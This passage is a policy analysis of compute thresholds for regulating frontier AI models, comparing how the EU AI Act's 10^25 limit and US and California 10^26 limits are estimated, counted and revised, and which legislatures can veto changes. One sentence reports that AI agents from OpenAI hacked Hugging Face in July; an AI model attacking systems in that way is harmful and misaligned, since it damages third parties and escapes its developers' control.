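Releasing a model under an open licence does not remove these duties. They have applied since 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission sent requests for information in late August and, according to Arab48, is reviewing replies from more than 30 companies.

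A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold. It can argue at the same time that the model's specific characteristics mean that, exceptionally, it poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the stricter class, though the provider can challenge the decision in the EU courts.

The timing makes this right hard to use. In 2025 the Joint Research Centre published *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study by Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla (a separate 2024 paper has the same main title). The four experts think developers typically know one to three weeks before the main training run begins that a model will cross the threshold. A provider would then have to show that the model is safe before training it. They suggest the provider could compare the planned design with existing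 models, but this seems unlikely to persuade anyone if the new model is meant to be better.

### Estimating compute and counting the models

The study describes two ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, usually 20 to 60 per cent. Ten thousand chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 per cent utilisation, would reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days.

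The other method starts from the model:

compute = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal numbers) active at each step, and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 17 trillion tokens would therefore take 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just above the threshold.

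For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this formula gives 3.8 × 10^25, and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. But the hardware and model methods can differ by a factor of two when some inputs are guesses. The experts therefore suggest that regulators might allow a margin of error. That is sensible, but the Commission's diesel limits show how a margin of error can grow to include other allowances.

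By mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that were probably trained with at least 10^25 operations. It thought another 22 fell below that threshold but could not rule them out. Many developers do not publish their compute, so Epoch often inferred it from test scores. When Epoch checked this method against known cases, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The count is more than a year old, and today's number is surely higher.

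Forecasts of how many models will exceed the threshold vary widely. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expected between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Estimates in the Joint Research Centre study ranged from 25 to 2,007 for dates between August 2025 and August 2026, a spread that would make it hard for a regulator to plan its staffing.

### Should the number rise or fall?

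Whether the limit should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If it is meant to cover every model above a fixed level of ability, it should fall as training becomes more efficient, to about 1.1 × 10^24 after two years in the earlier illustration. But if it is meant to cover only the most advanced models of the day, it should rise with the size of the largest training runs. The study estimates that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, which would raise the limit to between 1.6 × 10^26 and 2.5 × 10^26 after two years, more than 140 times the limit in the first case.

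The four experts recommend that the threshold keep pace with the most advanced models. They would use compute to identify the top 10 to 20 and raise the threshold to 10^26. They argue that the current threshold covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that regulators can properly evaluate only a limited number. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because doing so could bring in many older models.

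On Epoch's list, 25 of the 33 models have a numerical estimate, and only two of those, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, are above 10^26. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would have left the other 23 below it, but might not have kept the number of models above it between 10 and 20 for long. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These totals are cumulative and include older models, but 10^26 would probably soon need revising too.

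The experts also recommend reviewing the limit twice a year, with continuous assessment by a dedicated body. They considered an automatic formula that would set the limit at a tenth of the largest known training run. With Grok-3 as the largest, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, the limit would have been 4.6 × 10^25. The formula would keep the limit in step with the largest models without a new decision each time, but it would ignore gains in efficiency. A leading company could also change the limit for its rivals through what it disclosed about its own training.

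The experts expect compute to become a less reliable guide to a model's ability. In the past, most improvements came from one large initial training run. Developers now also improve models by training them on text that other models generate, having them practise against themselves, and letting them compute for longer on each question. Compute and ability are still linked, and the experts still consider compute the best measure available before a model is released. But they admit that their advice would probably have been different a year earlier, and that much of it rests on limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies.

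The study acknowledges that questions such as which models to cover and when to update the limit are difficult to answer "from a purely scientific perspective". One example is whether the limit should follow a fixed level of ability or the current frontier. Experts can estimate how many models each approach would cover, but they have no special authority to decide how many should be left out. Even the shortage of evaluators is partly political, because legislators help decide the budget of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

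### The power to change the number

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds and to supplement benchmarks and indicators when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it because it makes huge training runs cheaper. The phrase "state of the art" and the definition of high-impact capabilities seem to favour keeping the threshold in step with the most advanced models, but the text leaves the Commission a lot of discretion.

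A court would probably accept a large increase in the 10^25 threshold. The General Court objected to the diesel factors because the Commission had altered a limit it had no power to change, whereas the AI Act explicitly lets the Commission amend the threshold. An increase unrelated to the state of the art would be easier to challenge.

Under Article 97, the Commission's power to change the threshold lasts five years from 1 August 2024, and the Commission must report on it at least nine months before the period ends. The power is then extended automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the end, by about 1 May 2029. Either can also revoke the power at any time.

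A new threshold takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months of receiving it, and either can extend this period by another three months. An objection in Parliament needs the usual 361 votes. If both bodies say early that they will not object, the new threshold can take effect sooner.

With reviews twice a year and a six-month wait, the Commission could be preparing the next revision before the previous one took effect. At the growth rate in the study, the largest training runs would roughly double in size during those six months. The Commission could allow for this by choosing a threshold suited to the date it would take effect, but it would then be asking legislators to approve a number based on a forecast.

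An objection would leave the limit at 10^25, so it would suit some opponents much better than others. MEPs who thought an increase to 10^26 was too lenient could reject it with little downside, because the old limit would keep the stricter duties in place for more models. Critics of the diesel limits faced a much harder choice in 2016, because a veto would have left the road test with no limits at all. Governments that want a higher limit gain nothing from a veto, since the Commission must first propose the increase.

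### A revision that has not arrived

The Commission has discussed a revision for more than a year. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief national governments on its plans in September 2025. France and Germany wanted a higher limit to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision and a mechanism for rebutting the presumption, presumably one stronger than the existing right to contest it.

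In February 2026 an internal European Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April the Commission still had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one. The Commission's text of the Act, consolidated to 27 July 2026, still shows 10^25. No draft delegated act or public consultation on a new number seems to have followed by early October.

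Whether France and Germany's position politicises the limit depends on their reason for it. Epoch's list includes two models from the French company Mistral, estimated at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25, and a limit of 10^26 would exclude both. The four experts also recommended 10^26, because they wanted regulators to concentrate on the most advanced models. Supporting innovation is one of the Act's aims, so a government can ask for lighter rules for everybody without politicising the limit. Raising it to spare a national company would be politicisation, even if the new limit matched the experts' advice.

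The right to object does not help when the Commission does nothing, because there is no act to reject. When the Commission missed the legislature's deadline for setting hormone-disruptor criteria, a court ruled the delay unlawful. But Article 51(3) requires an amendment only "when necessary" and sets no date, so a similar lawsuit about the compute threshold would be much harder to win.

The European Parliament and Council could have changed the 10^25 threshold in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026 that amended the AI Act. Because it was ordinary legislation, MEPs and governments could propose any figure. According to Bertuzzi, the Commission preferred to keep the threshold out of its wider simplification plans. The regulation's stated aim was to simplify the Act's implementation through targeted amendments. It postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, which are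 a separate category, but did not change Articles 51 to 55 or Annex XIII.

The Omnibus rewrote parts of Article 97, but the power to change the 10^25 compute limit still runs from August 2024, with the same rights to object and revoke. The new text, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds two other delegated powers to the list, with their own five-year period from July 2026. The Omnibus also requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources. If that happens, it will weaken the argument that the limit should be raised because the regulator has too few evaluators.

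### Decisions outside the objection right

Setting the 10^25 threshold is one of several decisions that determine which models the Act covers and what their providers must do. The table shows which of these decisions Parliament or the Council can block.

| Decision | Form it takes | Can either body block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing 10^25 | Delegated act | Yes |
| Changing the criteria for designating models | Delegated act | Yes |
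| Designating a single model | Commission decision | No |
| Rejecting a provider's argument that its model is safe | Commission decision | No |
| Explaining which models count as general-purpose | Commission guidelines | No |
| Explaining how to count compute and treat modified models | Commission guidelines | No |

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of 60 experts. It must find, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. The criteria include the size of the model and its training data, its benchmark results and how many people and businesses use it. Parliament can object to the Commission's changes to the criteria, but not to how it applies them to a particular model. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

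The experts would rather designate a small model that turned out to be dangerous than lower the limit for everyone. Raising the limit to 10^26 would make the system depend more on designation, because many more capable models would fall below it. Legislators could vote on that increase, but not on which of the newly exempt models the Commission later designated.

The Commission used a different kind of discretion in its guidelines of July 2025. The Act's articles set no compute figure for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, so the Commission supplied one. Under the guidelines, a model normally qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Epoch AI estimated that at least 324 models were above 10^23 at the end of May 2025, almost ten times as many as it found above 10^25. Not all of them would be general-purpose,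 and providers of models below 10^25 have lighter duties. Still, the 10^23 figure probably affects many more models than the 10^25 threshold, where Parliament can veto changes.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original was trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the cutoff is 10^25. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original's training compute, the cutoff is a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

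This spares thousands of businesses that make small adjustments to large models. But *Training Compute Thresholds* notes that some later training methods can greatly improve particular abilities with fairly little compute. A company could use one of these methods to make a model much better at something dangerous while staying far below a third. The original provider would still have its own duties but might not know about the change.

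The counting method can matter just as much, because it could change the result by a factor of ten while the number in Article 51 stayed the same. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, into one. Adding the figures gives 9 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, while using only the largest gives 9 × 10^24, which is below it. The study recommends using the largest by default, on the grounds that combining models does not necessarily create new abilities, though it concedes that developers might use this method to hide compute. It also recommends leaving out the compute spent on generating artificial training data, even though a recital in the Act's preamble lists generating such data among the activities that enhance a model.

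Guidelines do not bind the courts, so a company could argue that the Commission had misread the Act. Most companies will probably follow them anyway, because the Commission also decides whom to investigate. Parliament can pass a resolution criticising guidelines, but the Commission can ignore it. The US Congress, by contrast, can cancel some guidance under the Congressional Review Act, as it did in 2018 with guidance on car loans.

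Parliament also cannot veto the Commission's procedures for evaluating models and imposing fines. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* describes a draft implementing regulation on these procedures, which covers access to a model's internal parameters and source code. According to LexisNexis, this regulation was at the top of the Commission's list for 2026.

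### Does the check push decisions elsewhere?

The Commission has a reason to prefer instruments that Parliament cannot veto. A delegated act on the threshold takes three to six months to get through scrutiny and could be publicly rejected, while guidelines need no vote and the Commission can revise them at any time. Its record so far is consistent with this explanation. It issued guidelines with a new number in July 2025 but has not changed the 10^25 threshold in more than a year of discussion.

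But this is weak evidence that the veto caused the difference. Companies needed guidance before their duties began in August 2025, and the Commission would probably have written it with or without a veto. The Commission may have kept the 10^25 threshold because changing it would have made planning harder for developers, or because experts and governments wanted a revision for different reasons. It also could not have changed the threshold through guidelines, because the Act requires a delegated act for that. Any shift is more likely to happen in the counting methods, which the Commission can use to change the effective limit without changing the legal one.

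There is a strong case against putting designations to a legislative vote. A newly released model might have a dangerous ability that nobody predicted, and waiting up to six months could defeat the purpose of designating it. The decision also requires evidence about one company's product, some of it confidential, which the AI Office and its scientific panel can examine more easily than 720 MEPs can. And a vote on a single model would attract intense lobbying from its developer and its rivals. The old American legislative veto shows the danger of voting on individual cases, since in *Chadha* it let the House decide whether one man could stay in the country.

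Courts are better placed to check such decisions, because the provider has a direct interest and can usually sue. This protects companies from excessive designation but does little for people who think the Commission has designated too few models. Outsiders can find it very hard to get a court to hear their case, as Paris, Brussels and Madrid discovered over the diesel limits. A legislature could partly address this by requiring the Commission to publish its reasons when it declines to act on an alert from the scientific panel.

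The case for flexibility is weaker for the rules on counting compute. They apply to every developer, and deciding whether to add up the compute of combined models is rarely an emergency. The experts reasonably argue that training methods change too quickly for a separate rule on each technique, and some of the detail belongs in guidelines. But a rule that can move a model across the 10^25 line has much the same effect as a new threshold. The legislature could have required a delegated act for such rules, with a shorter objection period, and left the rest to the Commission.

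## The US 10^26 threshold and who may change it

The European Commission can revise the AI Act's 10^25 threshold unless the Parliament or the Council objects. No US federal official has a similar power over 10^26. The Biden administration used the figure in an executive order and an export rule, but the Trump administration dropped both, and Congress hasn't passed any of the bills that contain it. The figure remains in California law. The measures that use it differ widely in who could change it.

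### Two measures that Congress never voted on

Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations. The companies had to describe their safety tests and how they protected their models' weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) from theft. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. The commerce secretary was supposed to replace both placeholder figures with new technical conditions and update these regularly, after consulting other departments but without a vote in Congress.

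The department proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when Trump took office on 20 January 2025. He revoked the order that day, ending the threshold after less than 15 months.

A week before the revocation, the department had issued a rule under its export powers. It generally required a licence to export the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published them openly. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the department, now under Trump, announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

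Congress could have cancelled the export rule with a CRA resolution, which Trump would presumably have signed, and the ban on reissue would then have applied. Because the department dropped the rule itself, a later administration can bring back the same threshold without a new law. The CRA is much less useful for making an agency keep a limit than for stopping it from imposing one. Members who wanted to keep the export rule had no good way to save it, because Trump would also have had to sign a resolution disapproving a formal rescission.

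### S. 2938 and its approval vote

On 29 September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). The bill would use the 10^26 threshold to define an "advanced artificial intelligence system" in statute. Developers of these systems would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

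The energy secretary could propose a new definition through a rule, but the rule would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. That satisfies *Chadha*, because both chambers would vote and the president would have to sign. But the bill sets no deadline for the vote and provides no fast procedure, so the resolution would go through the Senate like other legislation, most of which needs 60 votes (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

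Forty-one senators could keep the threshold at 10^26 even if the Energy Department, the House, the president and the other 59 senators all wanted to change it. Committee chairs and party leaders could also block a change by never scheduling a vote. Cancelling a rule under the CRA is much easier, since 51 senators are enough.

The secretary's power to propose adds very little to what the government can already do. The president can ask Congress to amend a statute at any time, and any member can introduce a bill with a different number. Proposing the change by rule would take more work, because agencies normally have to publish a draft and answer comments first. But it would give Congress a reasoned proposal with a public record, which might persuade a few senators.

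Congress might also get the proposal too late. In the earlier illustration, matching the abilities of a 10^26 model would take only 3.3 × 10^25 operations after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. If the secretary proposed 3.3 × 10^25 after the first year and Congress took another year to approve it, the new limit would already be three times too high for its purpose. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of almost 2,200 over the testing programme's seven years.

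The secretary could avoid some of this by proposing a formula, since the bill does not require the new definition to be a fixed number. The limit could, for example, fall each year in line with a published measure of training efficiency. The change would then need 60 Senate votes only once. But whoever measured efficiency would then determine future revisions, and senators who understood that might be less willing to approve the formula.

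There is a reasonable case for making the number hard to change. It would determine which companies must give the government their source code and weights, which is a political question as well as a technical one. If changing the number requires broad support, a new president also can't scrap it on the first day in office, as happened to the reporting threshold in 2025. If the secretary's proposal failed, the old limit would stay in force, so developers above 10^26 would still have to submit their systems for testing. But the same 41 senators could block a correction that almost every expert supported.

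The approval vote might not cover the rules for counting operations. S. 2938 applies to systems "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, but doesn't specify whether later fine-tuning or the generation of artificial training data counts. Its separate definition of "computing power" includes the resources used to deploy and run a model. The Energy Department would have to settle these points, probably in guidance, and could change how many models the law covered without proposing a new definition. Congress could cancel such guidance under the CRA, but the department wouldn't need its approval first.

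### Where the bill stands in 2026

In June 2026 Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a page on a bill-tracking site, still listed the bill's latest action as its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Interest revived after AI agents from OpenAI hacked the technology company Hugging Face in July. In September Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", according to Solender.

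House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ends after the November election. Trump dismissed the idea that AI could destroy humanity as a hoax. By 30 September Hawley was promoting a different plan, described in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, to make companies liable for harm done by AI agents they had designed recklessly. As of early October, S. 2938 has not become law.

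The S. 2938 threshold reappeared in 2026, however, in a much larger AI bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn prepared for the U.S. Congress. The bill has titles on chatbots and children's online safety, and another title repeats the S. 2938 definition word for word, with the same approval requirement and no deadline. The drafters may have copied the clause for convenience, but a second group of senators could end up voting for a nearly unchangeable number without having debated how to change it.

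Other bills avoid the problem by using financial criteria. The ATOMIC Act, a House bill to test AI systems for nuclear risks, also relies on the Energy Department and a seven-year programme, but it would apply only to developers that invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years, according to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*. The Frontier Act would base audits and assessments on a company's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). An investment threshold is easier to check against company accounts, and gains in training efficiency don't push a rich developer below it. However, it would not cover a smaller company that trains a dangerous model cheaply, which becomes more likely as efficiency improves.

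*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report published by Ya Libnan, describes talks among Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar about a bill that might not need a compute threshold. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. A reasonableness standard doesn't go out of date as a compute threshold does, but it leaves the secretary, and eventually the courts, to decide what developers must do. Congress would find it harder to check these decisions because many would each apply to a single company.

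### An approval vote for every major rule

S. 2938 would require approval for changes to a single definition, while the *Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny Act of 2025* (REINS Act) would require it for every major rule. Representative Kat Cammack introduced the House version, H.R. 142, on 3 January 2025, and Senator Rand Paul the Senate version, S. 485, on 6 February.

Under the Senate text, a major rule has no effect unless Congress enacts a resolution approving it within 70 days on which the chambers sit. Unlike S. 2938, the bill makes sure that the vote takes place:

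- The majority leader of each chamber must introduce the resolution within three sitting days.
- Committees lose control of it after 15 more, whether or not they have considered it.
- The Senate debates it for at most two hours and the House for one, with no amendments.
- Both chambers must hold a final vote by the end of the 70 days.

Because debate is limited, a simple majority in the Senate is enough. A bill intended to restrain agencies would therefore make a new compute limit easier to approve than S. 2938 would, since approval would take 51 senators instead of 60. If Congress passed both bills and the new definition counted as a major rule, the faster vote would probably satisfy S. 2938 too, because S. 2938 requires only a joint resolution approving the rule.

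A guaranteed vote is still a serious obstacle when different parties control the two chambers, since either can block the rule. If a resolution fails, Congress cannot consider another one on the same rule under this procedure until after the next election. A limit rejected early in one Congress might have to wait almost two years, during which the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of nine in the earlier illustration. In an emergency, the president could put a rule into force for 90 days without approval. That might stop a training run about to start, but a developer could postpone the run until the 90 days were over.

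The bill treats looser and stricter limits very differently. It exempts "deregulatory" actions from both approval and disapproval, so an agency could presumably raise a compute limit without any vote, while lowering it would need majorities in both chambers. Congress would even lose the fast veto that it now has over a looser rule. This is hard to justify on grounds of accountability, because raising the limit from 10^26 to 10^27 is as much a policy choice as lowering it to 10^25. (The text defines a deregulatory action as any repeal, replacement or modification of an existing regulatory action, which could literally include a stricter limit, but the sponsors can hardly have intended that.)

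Another provision would tie the compute limit to unrelated rules. A significant new rule would normally take effect only if the agency also took a deregulatory action to offset its cost or the White House budget director approved an exception. An energy secretary who wanted to lower the limit might first have to weaken a standard for refrigerators, for example. The budget director could also grant or refuse an exception for reasons unrelated to AI.

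The REINS Act gives the legislature more control over guidance than the EU's system does. Its definition of a major rule includes significant guidance documents, such as those that raise "novel legal or policy issues". Guidance on counting compute would probably qualify, so Congress would have to approve it. The European Parliament has no such vote on the Commission's guidelines on counting compute.

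Supporters of the REINS Act mainly argue that Congress should take more responsibility for regulations. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained in 2011 that presidents of both parties had used regulations to carry out policies Congress had failed to approve, and that this had made Congress less accountable. The Pacific Legal Foundation wants Congress to take an active role instead of a passive one. According to the bill's statement of purpose, compulsory votes will lead to more carefully drafted legislation. That is plausible for Congress's broad goals, since members who expect to vote on the details might write clearer instructions at the start. But the bill cannot make members study the details, and a two-hour debate leaves little time to examine a disputed estimate of training efficiency.

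The AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions, argues that the act would let politics, "not scientific judgment", decide regulations. But an agency's compute limit is only partly a scientific judgement. The AFL-CIO also argues that Congress already has ways to block a rule. This is correct, but the existing veto works mainly after a change of the party in power.

The Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University raised a more practical objection to the 2017 version, warning that a rule would fail if Congress did nothing. The 2025 text partly addresses this by requiring final votes, but the process would take a lot of time. Agencies issued more than 100 major rules during the lookback period that ended in January 2025. At up to two hours each, 100 rules would take up to 200 hours of Senate debate, giving party leaders good reason to cut the debates short.

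The House passed an earlier version of the REINS Act by 221 votes to 210, but it never became law. Both 2025 versions went to committee. Jay Obernolte, one of the House cosponsors, also leads an AI bill, the Frontier Act, with Lori Trahan. If Congress passed both acts, the REINS Act would require approval votes on major rules made under the Frontier Act.

### California's two answers

California's legislature considered two ways to keep a 10^26 threshold up to date. The first was in SB 1047, which it passed in August 2024. The bill required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm from models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the compute threshold each year by regulation. The regulations would have needed approval from a new Board of Frontier Models, but not from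 the legislature.

The cost condition limited this delegation. The agency could have lowered the compute figure to any level, but a model that cost less than $100 million to train would still have been outside the main definition. It seems sensible that legislators kept control of the cost figure and delegated the compute figure, which was the one likely to go out of date.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He objected to using size as a proxy for risk, much as Representative Hill objected to the payment app threshold. Annual updates could not have resolved this objection, because they could change only the number set as the threshold.

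A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the compute proxy but imposed lighter duties. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish safety information and report serious incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The California Department of Technology cannot change the threshold itself, but from 2027 it must review the definitions each year and recommend changes to the legislature. It must consider thresholds used elsewhere and whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them.

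Under both the California procedure and S. 2938, experts propose a change and legislators must pass a law to make it, but California's procedure is considerably easier in practice. A California bill needs 41 of 80 votes in the Assembly, 21 of 40 in the Senate and the governor's signature, and a minority in the Senate cannot block it by refusing to end debate. California's annual review also gives legislators a regular occasion to act, whereas S. 2938 would never require the energy secretary to propose anything.

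Changing the threshold this way is still slow. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and an ordinary California statute normally takes effect on 1 January of the year after it passes. Even if the legislature accepted a recommendation at once, the new figure would usually apply from January 2028, a year after the department calculated it. The delay matters less for SB 53 than it would for a ban, because a developer that escapes an outdated threshold only avoids publishing some documents.

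| Measure | Who sets or proposes a new figure | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order (revoked) | Commerce secretary sets it | None, though Congress could try to cancel a rule |
| 2025 export rule (abandoned) | Commerce Department sets it | None, though Congress could cancel the rule |
| S. 2938 (not passed) | Energy secretary proposes it | House majority and, in practice, 60 senators, plus the president's signature |
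| SB 1047 (vetoed) | State agency sets it with a board's approval | None in the legislature |
| SB 53 (in force) | State department recommends it | Majorities in both state houses, plus the governor's signature |

Congress could end California's use of the 10^26 threshold without voting on it. Ya Libnan reports that Senate negotiators are discussing a measure that would, in part, stop states from enforcing their laws on certain AI risks. If those included the risks SB 53 covers, California's annual reviews of the threshold would have little effect.

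### Limits set by treaty

In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) supports S. 2938 as a big step in the right direction, but also asks for disclosure before training begins and plans for international agreements. The document does not discuss who may change the 10^26 threshold. MIRI's draft treaty, published the same month, would ban training above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of that figure, and has a very different method of revision.

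The draft leaves revision to the treaty's own institutions and gives few parties a say so that changes can be made quickly. National legislatures would have their main vote when their country decides whether to join. In the US, joining would require the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 took part, compared with the 60 votes needed to change the number under S. 2938.

Requiring every legislature to approve each revision would make the treaty very hard to update. If 20 countries had joined and each legislature independently had a 95 per cent chance of approving a new limit, the chance of all 20 approving it would be about 36 per cent. Real votes would not be independent, since one country's refusal could encourage others, but the problem would remain. Any legislature could also delay its vote to win concessions on something else.

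Congress could still keep some control through the domestic law implementing the treaty. If that law copied the 10^24 figure, every revision would need another act of Congress, and the US could break the treaty by failing to pass one. If the law instead referred to whatever limit was in force under the treaty, revisions would apply automatically. An American company could then become liable for a training run under a limit that no American official had chosen, which might raise constitutional as well as political objections.

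A third option is for a US agency to adopt each revision by rule. Congress could then cancel the rule under the CRA, but the treaty would still bind the US, so members would have to weigh their objection to the number against the consequences of breaking the treaty. The CRA's ban on reissuing a cancelled rule would make a breach harder to fix, since the agency might be unable to adopt the same limit again even after Congress changed its mind.

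The implementing law could also let stricter limits apply at once, subject to a later veto, but require an approval vote before looser ones take effect. This would reverse the preference in the REINS Act and fit the 2025 statement on superintelligence, which demands scientific consensus and public support before anybody lifts the prohibition.

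## Do these checks add legitimacy or politicise expert judgement?

In most of these cases, legislators accepted or rejected a threshold that someone else had set. The procedure determined who had to assemble a majority, how long they had, and which rule would apply if they succeeded.

| Check | If legislators do nothing | Who can stop the number | Votes needed to stop it | Time | Can they amend it? | After a rejection |
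|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Congressional Review Act (water heaters, payment apps) | It stands | Both chambers with the president, or both over a veto | Simple majorities, or two-thirds of each chamber over a veto | 60 days to introduce a resolution, 60 sitting days for the fast Senate vote | No | Any earlier rule returns, and the agency needs a new law to issue a similar one |
| EU objection (diesel limits, hormone disruptors, soybeans) | It takes effect | Parliament or the Council | More than half of all MEPs, or a qualified majority of governments | Usually two to four months, or three to six under the AI Act | No | Any existing rule continues, and the Commission can try again |
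| UK negative procedure | It stands | Either House | Simple majority | Usually 40 days | No, with rare exceptions | The minister can make a new instrument |
| UK affirmative procedure (protests, online platforms) | It never becomes law | Either House | Simple majority | Usually no deadline | No, with rare exceptions | Any existing rule continues, and the minister can submit a new draft |
| S. 2938 (US bill on AI) | The old number stays | The House, the Senate or the president | A House majority, in practice 41 senators, or a presidential veto | No deadline | Only by passing a different law | The old number stays, and the energy secretary can propose another |

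Party control and convention affect how often legislatures use these checks at least as much as the formal rules do. The UK's formal checks look strongest, because a simple majority in one House is enough to reject an instrument. But the UK Parliament has rejected only about one instrument in 10,000, since the government usually controls the Commons and the Lords hold back by convention. MEPs use their veto far more often, even though they need an absolute majority.

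The rules on what happens after a rejection matter especially for a compute limit, because experts would have to revise it often. Only the Congressional Review Act (CRA) makes a second attempt legally harder than the first, so the Energy Department may struggle to write another standard for gas water heaters. The Commission, by contrast, had new hormone-disruptor criteria ready within months of Parliament's veto. But the other procedures have a drawback too, since they let a government keep bringing back almost the same text.

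### Lowering a limit from 10^26 to 10^25

Suppose that better training methods let developers build equally capable models with a tenth of the compute, and experts respond by lowering an AI limit from 10^26 operations to 10^25. Suppose also that each jurisdiction has an enabling act that allows this. (The EU's limit is already 10^25 and Congress has not passed S. 2938, so the example only illustrates the procedures.)

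Under the CRA, the lower limit could take effect 60 days after the agency submitted it, and would stand if Congress did nothing. To overturn it, opponents would need majorities in both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber without it. *The Untapped Potential of the Congressional Review Act* (Freeman and Stephenson, 2022) notes that the period for disapproving a rule can last six months because it is counted in sitting days. If the agency submitted the limit late in a session, the review would start again in the next one.

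Under the AI Act's procedure, the old limit would apply for another three months, or six if Parliament or the Council extended the period. The lower limit would then take effect unless 361 MEPs or a qualified majority of governments had objected.

A UK minister using the negative procedure could choose when the limit takes effect, and either House could annul it within about 40 days. Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses would have to approve it first. The protest regulations took about seven weeks from draft to signature, and the online platform thresholds took about ten. A government with a Commons majority could therefore probably complete the process before the EU's shortest normal period for an AI limit ended.

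Under S. 2938, the limit would stay at 10^26 until the House, the Senate and the president all approved the change. They would have no deadline, and 41 senators could block the change.

If legislators do nothing, the limit falls to 10^25 under the three veto procedures but stays at 10^26 under the two approval procedures, even though the experts and their evidence are the same. Requiring approval therefore favours developers when experts want to lower a limit. If experts wanted to raise it, requiring approval would favour caution, because the stricter limit would stay in place unless legislators approved the change.

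AI can advance considerably during the EU's maximum scrutiny period of six months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that AI task horizons were doubling roughly every four months. A task horizon is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. If the trend continued, horizons would grow by a factor of about 2.8 in those six months.

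That comparison cannot show how far a compute limit should fall. Task horizons measure what finished systems can do, and they can grow because developers use more compute, better methods or both. A system that completes tasks 2.8 times as long is not necessarily 2.8 times as dangerous. The comparison also does not show that legislators cause most of the delay. Ofcom published its register 33 months after the date of the user data behind its advice, and Parliament accounted for about ten weeks of that time.

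### Why a threshold contains a value judgement

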